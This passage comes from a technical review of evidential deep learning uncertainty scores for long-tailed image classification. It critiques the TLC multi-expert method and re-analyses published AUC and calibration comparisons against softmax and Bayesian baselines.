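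A second paper by Bengs and colleagues, from 2023, concluded that virtually no loss rewards a network for correctly stating its uncertainty about the class probabilities. Shen and colleagues reply that the proof covers only losses of a particular form, which most evidential methods do not use. They think it is still possible to train a network towards a well-chosen target distribution.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compare the distribution an evidential network learns with a reference distribution. The reference is the distribution of predictions that many ordinary networks would give for one input if each were trained on a separate training set of the same size from the same source. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on the particular data a network was trained on. They argue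 that an evidential network should output roughly this distribution.

Their analysis gives three reasons why it generally does not:

- The marginal likelihood loss depends only on the expected probabilities. Dirichlet parameters of (7, 3) and (70, 30) both give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the loss is the same, but u is 0.20 in one case and 0.02 in the other. The data do not identify S, and two training runs can end with different values.
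- Losses that are averaged over the Dirichlet, such as the expected squared error, have a minimum at infinite evidence when there is no penalty.
- A penalty that pulls every distribution towards a uniform one fixes this, but its weight then sets a total amount of uncertainty for the training images. Jürgens and colleagues call this an "uncertainty budget". Since the user chooses the weight, the level of uncertainty reflects that choice.

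Jürgens and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with one input variable and two classes, where the true probability of one class ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. They resampled the training set 100 times to obtain the reference distribution. Without a penalty, the averaged loss produced distributions that were far too narrow. Adding a penalty widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. In a further test, they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights. Without a penalty, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs under the averaged loss, and varied widely from run to run under the marginal likelihood loss. Adding a penalty slowed the growth and reduced the variation.

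Shen and colleagues go further and derive the exact distribution that a large family of evidential losses aims for. For a loss that combines expected cross-entropy with a KL penalty of weight λ on the whole Dirichlet, the ideal parameters for an input x are

αₖ = 1 + p(k | x)/λ

where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k. Because the true probabilities add up to 1, S = K + 1/λ. With ten classes, u is 0.50 when λ = 0.1, 0.09 when λ = 0.01 and 0.01 when λ = 0.001. The number of training images does not appear. In the count at the start of this section, the uniform prior enters once and each new image adds to the evidence against it. In the evidential loss, every image brings its own penalty, so a larger training set increases both sides equally.

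At the ideal minimum, S is the same for every input from the training distribution, whether its class has five images or 5,000 and whether or not it looks like another class. A constant score could not track test error or show which classes are rare. Any differences in S between classes would have to come from imperfect fitting and from how the network generalises.

The formula does not describe the original method exactly, however, because Jürgens and colleagues and Shen and colleagues analyse a penalty on all evidence, whereas Sensoy and colleagues remove the evidence for the correct class before they calculate theirs. With the original penalty, the best u does vary between inputs. It is zero where the label is certain and 0.89 where two classes overlap evenly. The original score can therefore be expected to rise with ambiguity, and so with error, but there is still no reason to expect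 it to rise with the number of missing examples.

### Uncertainty and the size of the training set

Shen and colleagues tested their prediction by training networks with several later evidential methods on samples of different sizes. They measured the average epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set, using mutual information, a quantity computed from the Dirichlet, instead of u. Test accuracy improved with more data, but the uncertainty stayed almost constant.

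Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, repeated the test with the original method, using seven training set sizes from 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Uncertainty showed no consistent trend with the original method or with DAEDL, a variant that also uses the density of the training data in feature space. With their own method, flexible EDL, uncertainty fell with every increase in data.

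Those sizes are totals for all ten classes, or about 50 to 5,000 images per class. Class sizes in CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 100 span the same range. If evidence behaved like a count, u should have fallen sharply over this range. But all ten classes grew together, so the test does not show what happens when a class with 50 images is trained alongside one with 5,000.

Flexible EDL replaces the Dirichlet with a weighted mixture of K Dirichlets, each leaning towards a different class. Besides the usual parameters αₖ, the network outputs the mixture weights and a number τ that controls how far each component leans. For an ambiguous digit, the mixture can then have one peak for "7" and another for "9", where a single Dirichlet would average the two. Yoon and Kim also drop the KL penalty, add a squared-error loss on the mixture weights and constrain the size of the network's layers.

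The steady fall is evidence that the method responds to data, but it doesn't show that the method measures the amount of data. Yoon and Kim's epistemic score is the total variance of the class probabilities. Their formula makes this variance shrink when the predictions concentrate on one class, even if the sum of the parameters stays the same. More training data usually makes predictions both more accurate and more concentrated, which could explain some of the decline. Yoon and Kim also tested flexible EDL on long-tailed data to see how well it predicts errors.

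### Why the scores can still be useful

The main reply to these criticisms is that most applications need only a ranking. To send the most doubtful 10% of images to a human, a user needs wrong predictions to have higher uncertainty scores than right ones, but the absolute values don't matter. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and suggest it is probably why evidential methods do well in such tests.

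Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, trained an evidential classifier with exponential evidence on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 76.1% on the whole test set, 96.5% on the half it was most confident about and 99.0% on the most confident fifth. Its average evidential uncertainty (u) was 0.32 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.77 on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. u distinguished the two kinds of image with an AUC of 88.0%, compared with 86.7% for the maximum class probability (MCP) of an ordinary network.

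To explain the second result, Shen and colleagues argue that an evidential classifier is better understood as an energy-based detector of unfamiliar inputs than as a measure of what the network has learned. Energy-based detectors start from an ordinary classifier and compute an "energy", the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Training lowers the energy of familiar inputs and raises it for examples of unfamiliar ones. The Dirichlet strength, S, plays a similar role. Training pushes S up to a fixed target on the training distribution, and methods that also train on unfamiliar images push S down on those.

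Their experiments fit this reading. They varied the penalty weight λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and four other image sets as the unfamiliar data. Smaller weights, which correspond to larger targets for S, generally gave better detection. If λ set a meaningful level of uncertainty, we would have little reason to expect the most extreme values to work best.

The explanation is less encouraging for rare classes, because they are part of the training distribution and training raises S on their images too. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would give test images from a rare class a high u only to the extent that the network failed to recognise them as similar to the few training images from that class.

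Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single network, which leaves out uncertainty about the network itself. They train several networks on random subsets of the training data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The spread narrows with more data because networks trained on large samples tend to agree. Prediction still takes a single pass, although training takes much longer.

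On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this bootstrap method was among the best at both detecting unfamiliar images and identifying wrong predictions, with the clearest gains on CIFAR-100. An older method that imitates an ordinary ensemble also did well. Unlike the standard loss, the bootstrap depends directly on the number of examples. Leaving out some images of a five-image class can change the prediction a lot, while leaving out the same share of 5,000 images usually changes it little. Both datasets are balanced, though, so the experiments do not show whether the method gives rare classes higher uncertainty.

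### Training images that produce no gradient

The calculations above assume that training can move the network towards the minimum of the loss. But when the network outputs zero evidence for every class, the image produces no gradient, so the network cannot learn from it. Pandey and Yu call the set of such outputs the zero-evidence region.

The problem appeared in an experiment with four handwritten digits. A small network with ReLU evidence, squared-error loss and no KL penalty learned two of them within a few iterations. The other two fell to zero evidence and stayed there, so training accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations. A softmax version of the same network soon classified all four correctly.

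The KL penalty cannot rescue such images, because it never raises the evidence for the true class. It can add to their number by pushing down wrong evidence until none is left. Pandey and Yu counted how many of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images had u of at least 0.99 after 200 epochs with the marginal likelihood loss and the penalty at full weight:

| Evidence function | Training images with u ≥ 0.99 |
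|---|---|
| ReLU | 100% |
| Softplus | 59% |
| Exponential | 97% |
| Exponential with Pandey and Yu's correction | 0.06% |

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in every class, so class size cannot explain these values. A prediction can be correct even when u is 0.99. With 100 classes, for example, u is 0.99 for an image with 0.9 units of evidence for the true class and none for the others.

Pandey and colleagues show that ReLU and softplus also give a weak training signal in the opposite case, when the network has strong evidence for a wrong class. Suppose that a ten-class network has 40 units of evidence for one wrong class and none for the others. Under the marginal likelihood loss, the gradient on that class's logit is 1/S = 1/50 = 0.02 with ReLU and 40/50 = 0.80 with the exponential. The choice of activation function therefore greatly affects how strongly a tail-class image's label corrects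 the network when the image receives a lot of head-class evidence.

The zero-evidence region might affect rare classes more than frequent ones. An image can leave the region only through updates from other images, and an image from a frequent class has more similar images to provide those updates. If so, rare classes would have a higher u because their training had stalled. This is a conjecture, since Pandey and Yu used balanced data. In their plot of 500 training images by learned features, the images with zero evidence were scattered among the others.

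Their correction adds a term for the true class t:

L_cor = −u log eₜ

Training treats the u in this term as a fixed weight. With exponential evidence, the gradient on the true class's logit is −u, so the term raises that logit most when there is no evidence and less as evidence increases. On CIFAR-100, the correction raised accuracy from 43.0% to 75.7% with the squared-error loss, but only from 76.1% to 76.4% with the marginal likelihood loss.

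This version cannot help a ReLU network, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The generalised method that Pandey and colleagues published in December 2025 uses the logit zₜ instead:

L_cor = −u zₜ when zₜ is negative, and 0 otherwise

The gradient at zero evidence is now −1 for any of the activation functions, the same gradient that cross-entropy gives a softmax network when the true class has almost no probability. Pandey and colleagues also propose a new activation function, exp(z) for negative logits and z + 1 for positive ones. It keeps the exponential's stronger gradient at low evidence without making the evidence grow exponentially when the logit is large.

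These corrections help the network learn from every image, but they also change u. In the CIFAR-100 test with house numbers, the 2023 correction lowered the average u from 0.32 to 0.27 on familiar images and from 0.77 to 0.76 on unfamiliar ones, with the same training images. The corrections weight each image by its own u and ignore the size of its class, whereas training methods for long-tailed data adjust for class size.

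## The experiment that set class-average uncertainty beside test error

The claim that evidential uncertainty can tell frequent classes from rare ones comes from a paper on combining several classifiers, which Li and colleagues published at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2022. An earlier method, RIDE, trained several classifiers, or experts, on the same long-tailed data and combined their outputs to make the predictions more stable. Li and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this approach: the predictions were often overconfident, and every expert had to train on every image, including the easy ones. Their method, Trustworthy Long-Tailed Classification (TLC), makes each expert an evidential classifier and uses the uncertainty mass, u, to address both.

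### Merging the experts' uncertainties

The experts share the first layers of a network and then branch. Each branch outputs its own evidence, so an image has a separate S and u for every expert. Li and colleagues train the experts with the marginal likelihood loss plus the KL penalty of Sensoy and colleagues. They increase the penalty's weight throughout training, so on CIFAR-100-LT it reaches full strength after 200 epochs instead of ten. A small extra loss term encourages the experts' predictions to differ.

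For two experts with uncertainties u₁ and u₂, Dempster's rule gives

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − C)

The conflict factor, C, multiplies each belief mass of the first expert by each belief mass that the second expert gives to a different class, and adds up the products. In their supplement, Li and colleagues rewrite it as

C = (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂) − Σₖ b₁ₖb₂ₖ

where b₁ₖ and b₂ₖ are the two experts' belief masses for class k. For given values of u₁ and u₂, the conflict is largest when the experts believe in entirely different classes.

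TLC merges only the uncertainties in this way. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022), which applies the same rule to several views of one object, also merges the belief masses:

bₖ = (b₁ₖb₂ₖ + b₁ₖu₂ + b₂ₖu₁) / (1 − C)

Suppose there are ten classes and the first expert has 10 units of evidence for "cat" and none for anything else. Then S is 20, and both u and the belief in "cat" are 0.50. The second expert also has 10 units, either for "cat" or for "dog":

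| Second expert's evidence | C | Merged u | Merged belief in "cat" | Merged belief in "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for "cat" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10 for "dog" | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the experts agree, C is zero and u is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. When they disagree, C is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 and u is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33.

Disagreement therefore leaves more uncertainty than agreement does, but 0.33 is still less than the 0.50 that each expert had alone. The merged u never exceeds u₁ or u₂, because the formula for C gives 1 − C = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂ + Σₖ b₁ₖb₂ₖ, which is at least as large as either of them. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* lists this result among the rule's advantages. *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (2024) objects that uncertainty should depend on the quality of the sources and should not fall just because there are more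 sources, especially when they conflict.

When the experts disagree, K/u for the merged u is 30, which corresponds to 20 units of evidence, the two experts' combined evidence. When they agree, K/u is 40, which corresponds to 30 units, 10 more than they had combined. The extra evidence would make sense if the experts were independent, but TLC's experts share layers and learn from the same images, so adding experts doesn't add images of a rare species.

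For more than two experts, Li and colleagues multiply all the uncertainties and divide by 1 − C for each pair of neighbouring experts. This is a shortcut, because Dempster's rule compares each new expert with the merged opinion of all the earlier ones. Suppose two experts each have 10 units of evidence for "cat" and a third has 10 for "dog". Dempster's rule gives u = 0.20 in any order. The shortcut gives 0.22 if the "dog" expert comes second and 0.17 if it comes first or last.

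TLC predicts the class from a weighted average of the experts' evidence, which it calculates separately from the merged uncertainty u. If three experts each have 10 units of evidence for "cat", the average is still 10 units, which would give u = 0.50, but the merged u is 0.125. The uncertainty score that accompanies a TLC prediction is therefore not the uncertainty mass of the Dirichlet distribution behind that prediction.

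### How many experts an image gets

TLC saves computation by adding experts only while the earlier ones remain uncertain. Each expert has a "prefix weight" for each image. The first expert's is 1, the second's is u₁, the third's is the merged u of the first two, and so on. An expert trains on an image only if its prefix weight for that image exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.54 for CIFAR-100-LT. Because merging never raises u, once one expert skips an image, all later ones skip it too.

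With 100 classes, the first expert's uncertainty u falls to 0.54 when it has about 85 units of evidence, and the image then does not go on to a second expert. If the first three experts agree and are equally uncertain, the image reaches the fourth only when each has a u above 0.81, which means fewer than 23 units of evidence each.

The prefix weights also determine how much each expert contributes to a prediction. Li and colleagues divide each weight by a constant, 0.2 for CIFAR-100-LT, and take the exponential. With weights of 1, 0.60 and 0.36, the three experts would contribute 85%, 12% and 3% of the prediction.

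Li and colleagues counted how many experts, up to four, each CIFAR-100-LT image used. Images that used one expert dominated the head classes, and images that used four dominated the tail classes. They had intended this pattern, but it adds little independent support for the uncertainty score u, because the number of experts is determined by comparing u with a series of thresholds. Dynamic engagement reduced the operations needed in training moderately, by 21% on CIFAR-100-LT and 8% on ImageNet-LT.

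Head classes get fewer experts because extra experts are supposed to help tail classes but make little difference to head classes. The accuracy results support this only weakly. Going from two experts to four on CIFAR-100-LT raised tail accuracy from 27.3% to 31.1%, but it also raised head accuracy from 67.3% to 70.2%. With four experts, the model classified 50.1% of all test images correctly, compared with 48.3% for RIDE.

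### The class averages

Li and colleagues tested whether the evidential score distinguishes head, medium and tail classes by computing uncertainty on the CIFAR-100-LT test images. They ordered the 100 classes from most to least frequent and averaged the uncertainty over each group of ten classes (1,000 test images). They plotted the averages for the evidential score, computed with three experts, beside those for other estimators, and added the test errors of the head, medium and tail regions for comparison. The other estimators in the paper are maximum class probability (MCP), Monte Carlo dropout and a Gaussian process.

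Li and colleagues concluded that the evidential score was the most consistent with the real test errors. They wrote that it therefore made the three regions easy to distinguish, since low uncertainty indicates a head class and high uncertainty a tail class.

Li and colleagues give class-by-class results in their supplement, where both the mean and the variance of u are larger in the tail classes. They interpret the larger variance as a sign that the score has detected more hard images in those classes.

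Part of the increase in variance could follow from the increase in the mean. Since u lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation can't exceed 0.22 when the mean is 0.05, but it can reach 0.50 when the mean is 0.50. A wide spread also means that some tail-class images have a low u. For example, if 60 of a class's 100 test images have u = 0.9 and the other 40 have u = 0.1, the mean is 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.39. The mean and variance would be the same whether the classifier recognises those 40 images or confidently mistakes them for a head class.

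### What the comparison can establish

"Most consistent" is a visual judgement. Li and colleagues report no correlation coefficient or other measure of agreement between the averages and the errors, so the paper does not show how much more closely the evidential score matched the errors than the other scores did.

The benchmark is also coarse, with only three error values for ten uncertainty averages. In the paper's main results, the three-expert version had test errors of 29.5%, 51.5% and 71.5% on head, medium and tail classes. Any score that rises steadily from frequent to rare classes puts these regions in the right order, so a reader has to choose between such scores by judging how steep or high their curves are.

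Neither is a reliable guide, because the estimators have different scales. The variance of a probability across dropout passes can't exceed 0.25, while the entropy of a prediction over 100 classes can reach 4.6. The evidential score stays between 0 and 1, like an error rate, but its level depends on the constant K in the formula and, in TLC, on the number of experts. Three agreeing experts that each have u = 0.9 have a merged u of 0.73, and three that each have u = 0.5 have a merged u of 0.13. Merging widens the gap from 0.40 to 0.60, so a curve from three experts can look steeper than a curve from one expert that has learned the same things.

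Li and colleagues do not specify how many experts the rival estimators had for the class averages. In a separate comparison of how well the same estimators predict errors, they report using one expert, yet all twelve evidential results are identical to those of the two-expert TLC in their main results. If the class averages compare three evidential experts with a single softmax network, some of the evidential advantage could come from having more experts.

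A fairer test would give every estimator the same three experts and add the entropy of their averaged softmax outputs as a natural baseline. A later paper, *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025), includes Li and colleagues' evidential score in a calibration comparison and reports that its own Bayesian predictive uncertainty did better.

Averaging over ten classes also makes any agreement look stronger. Suppose that test error rises in equal steps from 30% in the first group to 70% in the last, and that a score on the same scale rises with it. Within each group, the classes' errors and scores vary randomly and independently around the group's level, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The score would not help identify the harder classes within a group. Its correlation with error would be about 0.42 across the 100 classes but about 0.88 across the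 ten group averages, because averaging removes most of the random variation.

The classes within a group have similar numbers of training images. Classes in the first group have 329 to 500 images each and those in the last have 5 to 7, so the largest class in a group is only about one and a half times the size of the smallest. Differences in error or uncertainty between classes in the same group would therefore be mostly due to something other than size. Those differences could show whether the uncertainty score follows error when class size hardly changes, but the group averages hide them.

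The averages also rely on the true labels of the test images, so a user who has only the classifier's predictions can't reproduce them. Grouping by predicted class could give different averages. Suppose a tail class has 100 test images. The classifier recognises 30 of them, with u = 0.4, and assigns the other 70 to head classes, with u = 0.8. Grouped by true label, the class has an average u of 0.68. Grouped by predicted label, its average is 0.40 if no other images are assigned to it, and the 70 uncertain images raise the averages of the head classes. Errors of this kind are common. The three-expert TLC assigned 36% of the CIFAR-100-LT test images to a class in the wrong region.

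The finding that uncertainty "follows test error" supports calling frequent and rare classes "easy to distinguish" at most when comparing groups of classes whose members are already known. In Li and colleagues' own test of tail detection on single images, AUCs on this dataset were below 50%.

### Class size and class identity

The experiment also can't separate the effect of a class's size from the effect of its contents. The benchmark sets each class's size by its class number alone, and CIFAR-100 numbers its classes alphabetically, so "apple" keeps all 500 images and "worm" keeps 5. Retraining with new random starting weights does not change this, because the same classes are rare every time.

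Accuracy varies between classes even on perfectly balanced data, and some tail classes do better than head classes, according to earlier findings cited in *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs* (2023). Shinde et al. (2026), in *Beyond Static Costs*, found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 was noticeably less accurate on cats and dogs than on airplanes. They attribute this to variety within the class, since most airplanes have a similar shape while dogs come in many breeds. In CIFAR-10-LT, "airplane" is class 0 and always has the most images, so its low error could come from its 5,000 training images, its simple shape or both.

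With 100 classes, the problem is smaller for broad comparisons, because alphabetical order has no obvious connection with difficulty. If class difficulty had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the average over ten classes would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, far less than the 42-point gap between head and tail error in TLC. Class identity could therefore explain a bump between neighbouring groups, but probably not the overall rise.

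Class overlap matters more for individual classes. In CIFAR-100-LT at ratio 100, "woman" has 5 training images, while the similar class "girl" has 98. "Wardrobe" has 6, but fewer classes look like it. The loss calculations for overlapping classes suggest that the network could give pictures of women a lot of evidence for "girl", and so a low u, while still giving pictures of wardrobes a high u. Two classes of almost the same size could therefore have very different average uncertainties.

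A larger problem, even if difficulty is evenly spread, is that error and class size are closely linked on this benchmark. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, trained a plain softmax network on CIFAR-100-LT at the same imbalance ratio, with three random seeds. Its average test errors were 33% on head classes, 62% on medium classes and 89% on tail classes. An uncertainty score would rise from head to tail whether it depended only on the number of training images or only on how often the network was wrong, so the group averages of Li and colleagues fit both explanations.

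One remedy is to vary which classes are rare. *AIR* (2024), a study of networks that learn new classes in stages, randomly reassigns class sizes for each data seed. If Li and colleagues' experiment were repeated this way, "worm" would have 5 images in one run and perhaps 300 in another, and the change in its average u would show the effect of size. Another remedy is to measure difficulty separately. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) ranks classes by recall, the share of a class's images that the network recognises, averaged over sixteen trained models. Such a ranking, taken from balanced data, would let researchers compare rare and frequent classes of equal difficulty.

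### The effect of the KL penalty

Li and colleagues also tested which parts of TLC make the uncertainty useful. They trained three experts on CIFAR-100-LT with and without the KL penalty, and with and without dynamic engagement:

| KL penalty | Dynamic engagement | Accuracy | AUC, unfamiliar images | AUC, failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 49.2% | 53.4% | 77.7% |
| no | yes | 48.9% | 42.4% | 61.6% |
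| yes | no | 49.3% | 53.2% | 77.2% |
| no | no | 49.1% | 45.8% | 63.7% |

Removing the penalty from the full method hardly changed accuracy but cut the failure-prediction AUC from 77.7% to 61.6%, well below the 76.3% that Li and colleagues report for MCP. Dynamic engagement made little difference to any of the results when the penalty was present.

The penalty probably matters so much because the marginal likelihood loss alone does not determine S, so u can vary between equally doubtful images. The penalty grows with the evidence for wrong classes, which limits this variation.

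The evidential score's advantage therefore depends on a penalty term that responds to wrong evidence, not to class size. Li and colleagues tested only two settings, the full penalty and no penalty, and did not report class averages without it. The ablation therefore does not show how much those averages would still rise towards the tail if the penalty were removed.

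## Evidential uncertainty against other estimators at predicting errors

A user classifying one photograph needs to know whether the prediction is wrong, which a class average cannot show. Published tests on long-tailed data differ on which score best predicts errors. The evidential score did better than maximum class probability (MCP) in the first comparison, but MCP did better overall in a later paper with the same first author.

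### The first comparison

Li and colleagues tested the evidential score and three other estimators on CIFAR-100-LT. For each measure, the table compares, in percent, the evidential score with the best of the other three, which is not always the same estimator.

| Measure | Score | All | Head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | evidential | 77.9 | 85.7 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
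| | best rival | 76.4 | 84.6 | 80.9 | 58.2 |
| FPR-95 (lower is better) | evidential | 78.3 | 64.3 | 77.7 | 91.2 |
| | best rival | 79.4 | 65.4 | 75.7 | 89.1 |
| ECE (lower is better) | evidential | 23.2 | 27.8 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| | best rival | 23.9 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 32.6 |

The evidential score was the best of the four in eight of these twelve comparisons and the worst in the other four, which were AUC for medium classes, FPR-95 for medium and tail classes, and ECE for head classes. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it beat the other estimators on all tasks, especially on tail classes.

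An AUC of 60.0% on tail classes is not far above the 50% of random guessing. The 1.8-point lead over the next-best estimator is also small given the number of test images. The tail region has about 3,300, of which the classifier gets roughly 1,000 right, so the choice of test images alone gives each AUC a standard error of about one point. Li and colleagues do not report how much these results vary between training runs.

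The tail FPR-95 of 91.2% means that catching 95% of the errors would also require flagging 91% of the correct predictions. AUC and FPR-95 can rank the scores differently because FPR-95 depends heavily on the most confident mistakes. The evidential score could be better on most tail errors and still give a few very low uncertainty, for example when a tail-class image gets a lot of evidence for a similar head class.

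ECE measures the size of a calibration error but not its direction. The classifier gets about 70% of head-class images right, so overconfidence could produce its ECE of 27.8% there only if its average confidence were about 98%. An average of about 42% is more plausible, because with 100 classes the standard formula gives low probabilities unless there is a lot of evidence. Underconfidence of 20 to 30 points in every region would fit all three regional ECEs. The other estimators' ECEs rise from 14.5–19.7% on head classes to 32.6–34.7% on tail classes, which looks like ordinary softmax overconfidence. The evidential score's advantage in tail calibration may therefore come from lower confidence on all classes rather than on the hard ones in particular.

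It is also unclear which estimators the comparison includes. The evidential score may have had two experts instead of one. Two columns in the table are labelled "Entropy" and "MCS", which Li and colleagues do not name among the rivals in their text. One rival column has the same four ECE values as RIDE, the older multi-expert method, but different AUCs.

Their main results include a more clearly labelled comparison, with RIDE using MCP as its uncertainty score. RIDE's overall AUC was 76.3%, against 77.9% for two-expert TLC. Both had 60.0% on tail classes, and RIDE led by 79.5% to 78.7% on medium classes. Much of the evidential lead on tail classes therefore disappears when the other model also has several experts.

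The results on two other datasets were no clearer. On CIFAR-10-LT, TLC's overall AUC was between 83.5% and 83.9%, depending on the number of experts, and the best other method also had 83.9%. On its tail classes, TLC had at most 83.8%, while the best other method had 85.9%. On ImageNet-LT, no method had a tail AUC above 50%, so neither MCP nor the evidential score identified errors within the tail classes better than chance.

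### The comparison that reversed the order

Bolian Li, first author of the TLC paper, returned to the question with Ruqi Zhang in *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*. Their method, RF-DLC, combines several networks, which they justify with a Bayesian argument. When a class has only five training images, many different networks fit those images about equally well but give different predictions on new ones. A Bayesian prediction averages over all such networks, weighting each by how plausible the data make it.

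RF-DLC approximates this average with a few networks, called particles, which share their first layers. For ordinary classification, training maximises the following quantity, apart from constant factors:

Σᵢ [1/n(yᵢ)] × meanⱼ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θⱼ) − weight decay + λ × repulsion

n(yᵢ) is the number of training images in the class of image i, and θⱼ stands for the parameters of particle j. Dividing by n(yᵢ) gives every class the same total weight, as in the balanced test set. The repulsion term grows with the variance of each parameter across the particles, so it pushes the particles towards different solutions. Its weight decreases during training. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the particles' combined prediction.

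The method can also penalise chosen kinds of mistake more heavily, such as assigning a tail-class image to a head class. For ordinary accuracy, this option only rescales the first term.

Li and Zhang compare this Bayesian score with MCP and the evidential score by class region:

| Region | AUC: MCP | Evidential | Bayesian | ECE: MCP | Evidential | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.15 | 78.16 | 80.62 | 19.39 | 21.88 | 10.87 |
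| Head | 87.56 | 84.51 | 88.47 | 11.52 | 10.27 | 6.37 |
| Medium | 80.78 | 79.62 | 81.82 | 18.30 | 22.01 | 11.09 |
| Tail | 62.15 | 67.63 | 63.05 | 36.84 | 34.53 | 16.71 |

Li and Zhang do not name the dataset for this breakdown, but the overall values are closest to their results for CIFAR-100-LT. The evidential score had the lowest overall AUC and the highest overall ECE, but on tail classes it had the best AUC by 4.6 points, a larger lead than in the 2022 comparison. Li and Zhang write that the Bayesian score outperformed the others in every region, which is true for ECE but not for AUC.

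In the earlier paper, the evidential ECE was highest on head classes and lowest on tail classes, but here it rises from 10% on head classes to 35% on tail classes, much as it does for MCP. A different definition of confidence could explain this change, so the good tail calibration in the earlier paper may not hold for evidential classifiers in general.

*Long-tailed Classification from a Bayesian-decision-theory Perspective* (2023), which presents the same method under the name LBD, gives overall results for three datasets:

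| Dataset | AUC: MCP | Evidential | Bayesian | ECE: MCP | Evidential | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 79.98 | 83.20 | 86.83 | 14.33 | 13.24 | 9.84 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 80.48 | 77.37 | 81.24 | 23.75 | 21.64 | 10.35 |
| ImageNet-LT | 84.02 | 81.45 | 84.45 | 18.35 | 15.29 | 8.72 |

These are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations below 0.7 points. The evidential score's AUC was 3.2 points higher than MCP's on CIFAR-10-LT, but 3.1 points lower on CIFAR-100-LT and 2.6 points lower on ImageNet-LT. Its ECE was lower than MCP's on all three datasets, the opposite of the overall ECE result in the regional breakdown. The Bayesian score was best throughout, but its AUC was less than one point above MCP's on the two datasets with more classes.

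Model size does not explain these differences. With three classifiers on CIFAR-100-LT, RIDE, TLC and RF-DLC each had 1.41 million parameters and took between 43 and 45 minutes to train. However, the three scores came from different trained models. In the 2023 paper, MCP came from RIDE, the evidential score from TLC, and the Bayesian score from the new method, RF-DLC.

### Where the reversal comes from

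The published AUCs are enough to locate the difference. Suppose a test set has 100 images from each region, and accuracy is 70% on head classes, 50% on medium classes and 30% on tail classes, which is close to the results in both papers. The classifier then makes 150 right and 150 wrong predictions, which form 22,500 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. In 6,700 of those pairs, both images come from the same region. The other 15,800, or 70%, pair a wrong prediction in one region with a right prediction in another.

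Since the overall AUC is an average over all the pairs, the regional and overall values together determine the AUC for pairs from different regions:

| Source | Score | AUC, same region | AUC, different regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | MCP on RIDE | 75% | 77% |
| Li and colleagues | evidential, two experts | 75% | 79% |
| Li and Zhang | MCP | 77% | 81% |
| Li and Zhang | evidential | 77% | 78% |
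| Li and Zhang | Bayesian | 78% | 82% |

Pairs from different regions mostly test whether a score is higher in regions where errors are common, as Li and colleagues saw in their class averages. Their failure-prediction results fit this, because the evidential score's whole advantage over RIDE comes from these pairs. In the later paper, the same pairs account for all of the evidential score's disadvantage. Its value on them barely changed, from 79% to 78%, while MCP's rose from 77% to 81%.

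The reversal on CIFAR-100-LT therefore comes mainly from a change in the baseline. Li and Zhang gave RIDE three experts, whereas Li and colleagues do not list the number in their results. Other differences in training could also matter.

The overall AUC depends little on tail classes. In the same calculation, only 2,100 of the 22,500 pairs (9%) lie within the tail region, so the evidential score's 5.5-point lead over MCP there adds half a point to its overall AUC. A user who mainly needs to catch errors on tail-class images could reasonably prefer the evidential score despite its lower overall result, if the tail lead also appears in other experiments.

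On ImageNet-LT, AUC differs much more between the two papers than between the estimators. It rose from 66.2% in the earlier paper to 84.0% in the later one for RIDE with MCP, and from 66.7% to 81.5% for three-expert TLC, although the accuracy of both methods stayed nearly the same, at about 55%. Neither paper explains the jump. Until it is explained, a gap of two or three points between estimators on this dataset is weak evidence that either is better.

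### Tuning and accuracy

The Bayesian score's lead depends on the repulsion weight λ. Li and Zhang varied it on CIFAR-100-LT:

| λ | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.15 | 75.94 | 13.40 |
| 0.000005 | 50.19 | 78.96 | 13.31 |
| 0.00005 | 50.20 | 79.25 | 12.45 |
| 0.0005 | 50.24 | 81.24 | 10.35 |
| 0.005 | 49.96 | 81.80 | 10.17 |
| 0.05 | 48.18 | 77.51 | 10.79 |

Without repulsion, the Bayesian score had a lower AUC than both MCP and the evidential score. The best setting raised its AUC by almost six points, while accuracy hardly changed. Li and Zhang chose their method's settings by grid search, but they report no search over the weight of the KL penalty, the nearest equivalent setting for an evidential classifier. TLC's failure prediction depends heavily on that weight, so they compared a tuned method with one that tuning might have improved.

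Plain ensembles also did well at ranking errors. Li and Zhang built one ensemble of three networks trained with the class-balanced loss of Cui and colleagues, and another of three trained with LDAM, a loss that sets a wider margin for rare classes. Their AUCs were 80.7% and 80.3%, against 77.4% for the evidential score. Both ensembles were much less well calibrated than the Bayesian method, RF-DLC, with ECEs of 17.4% and 19.3% against its 10.4%.

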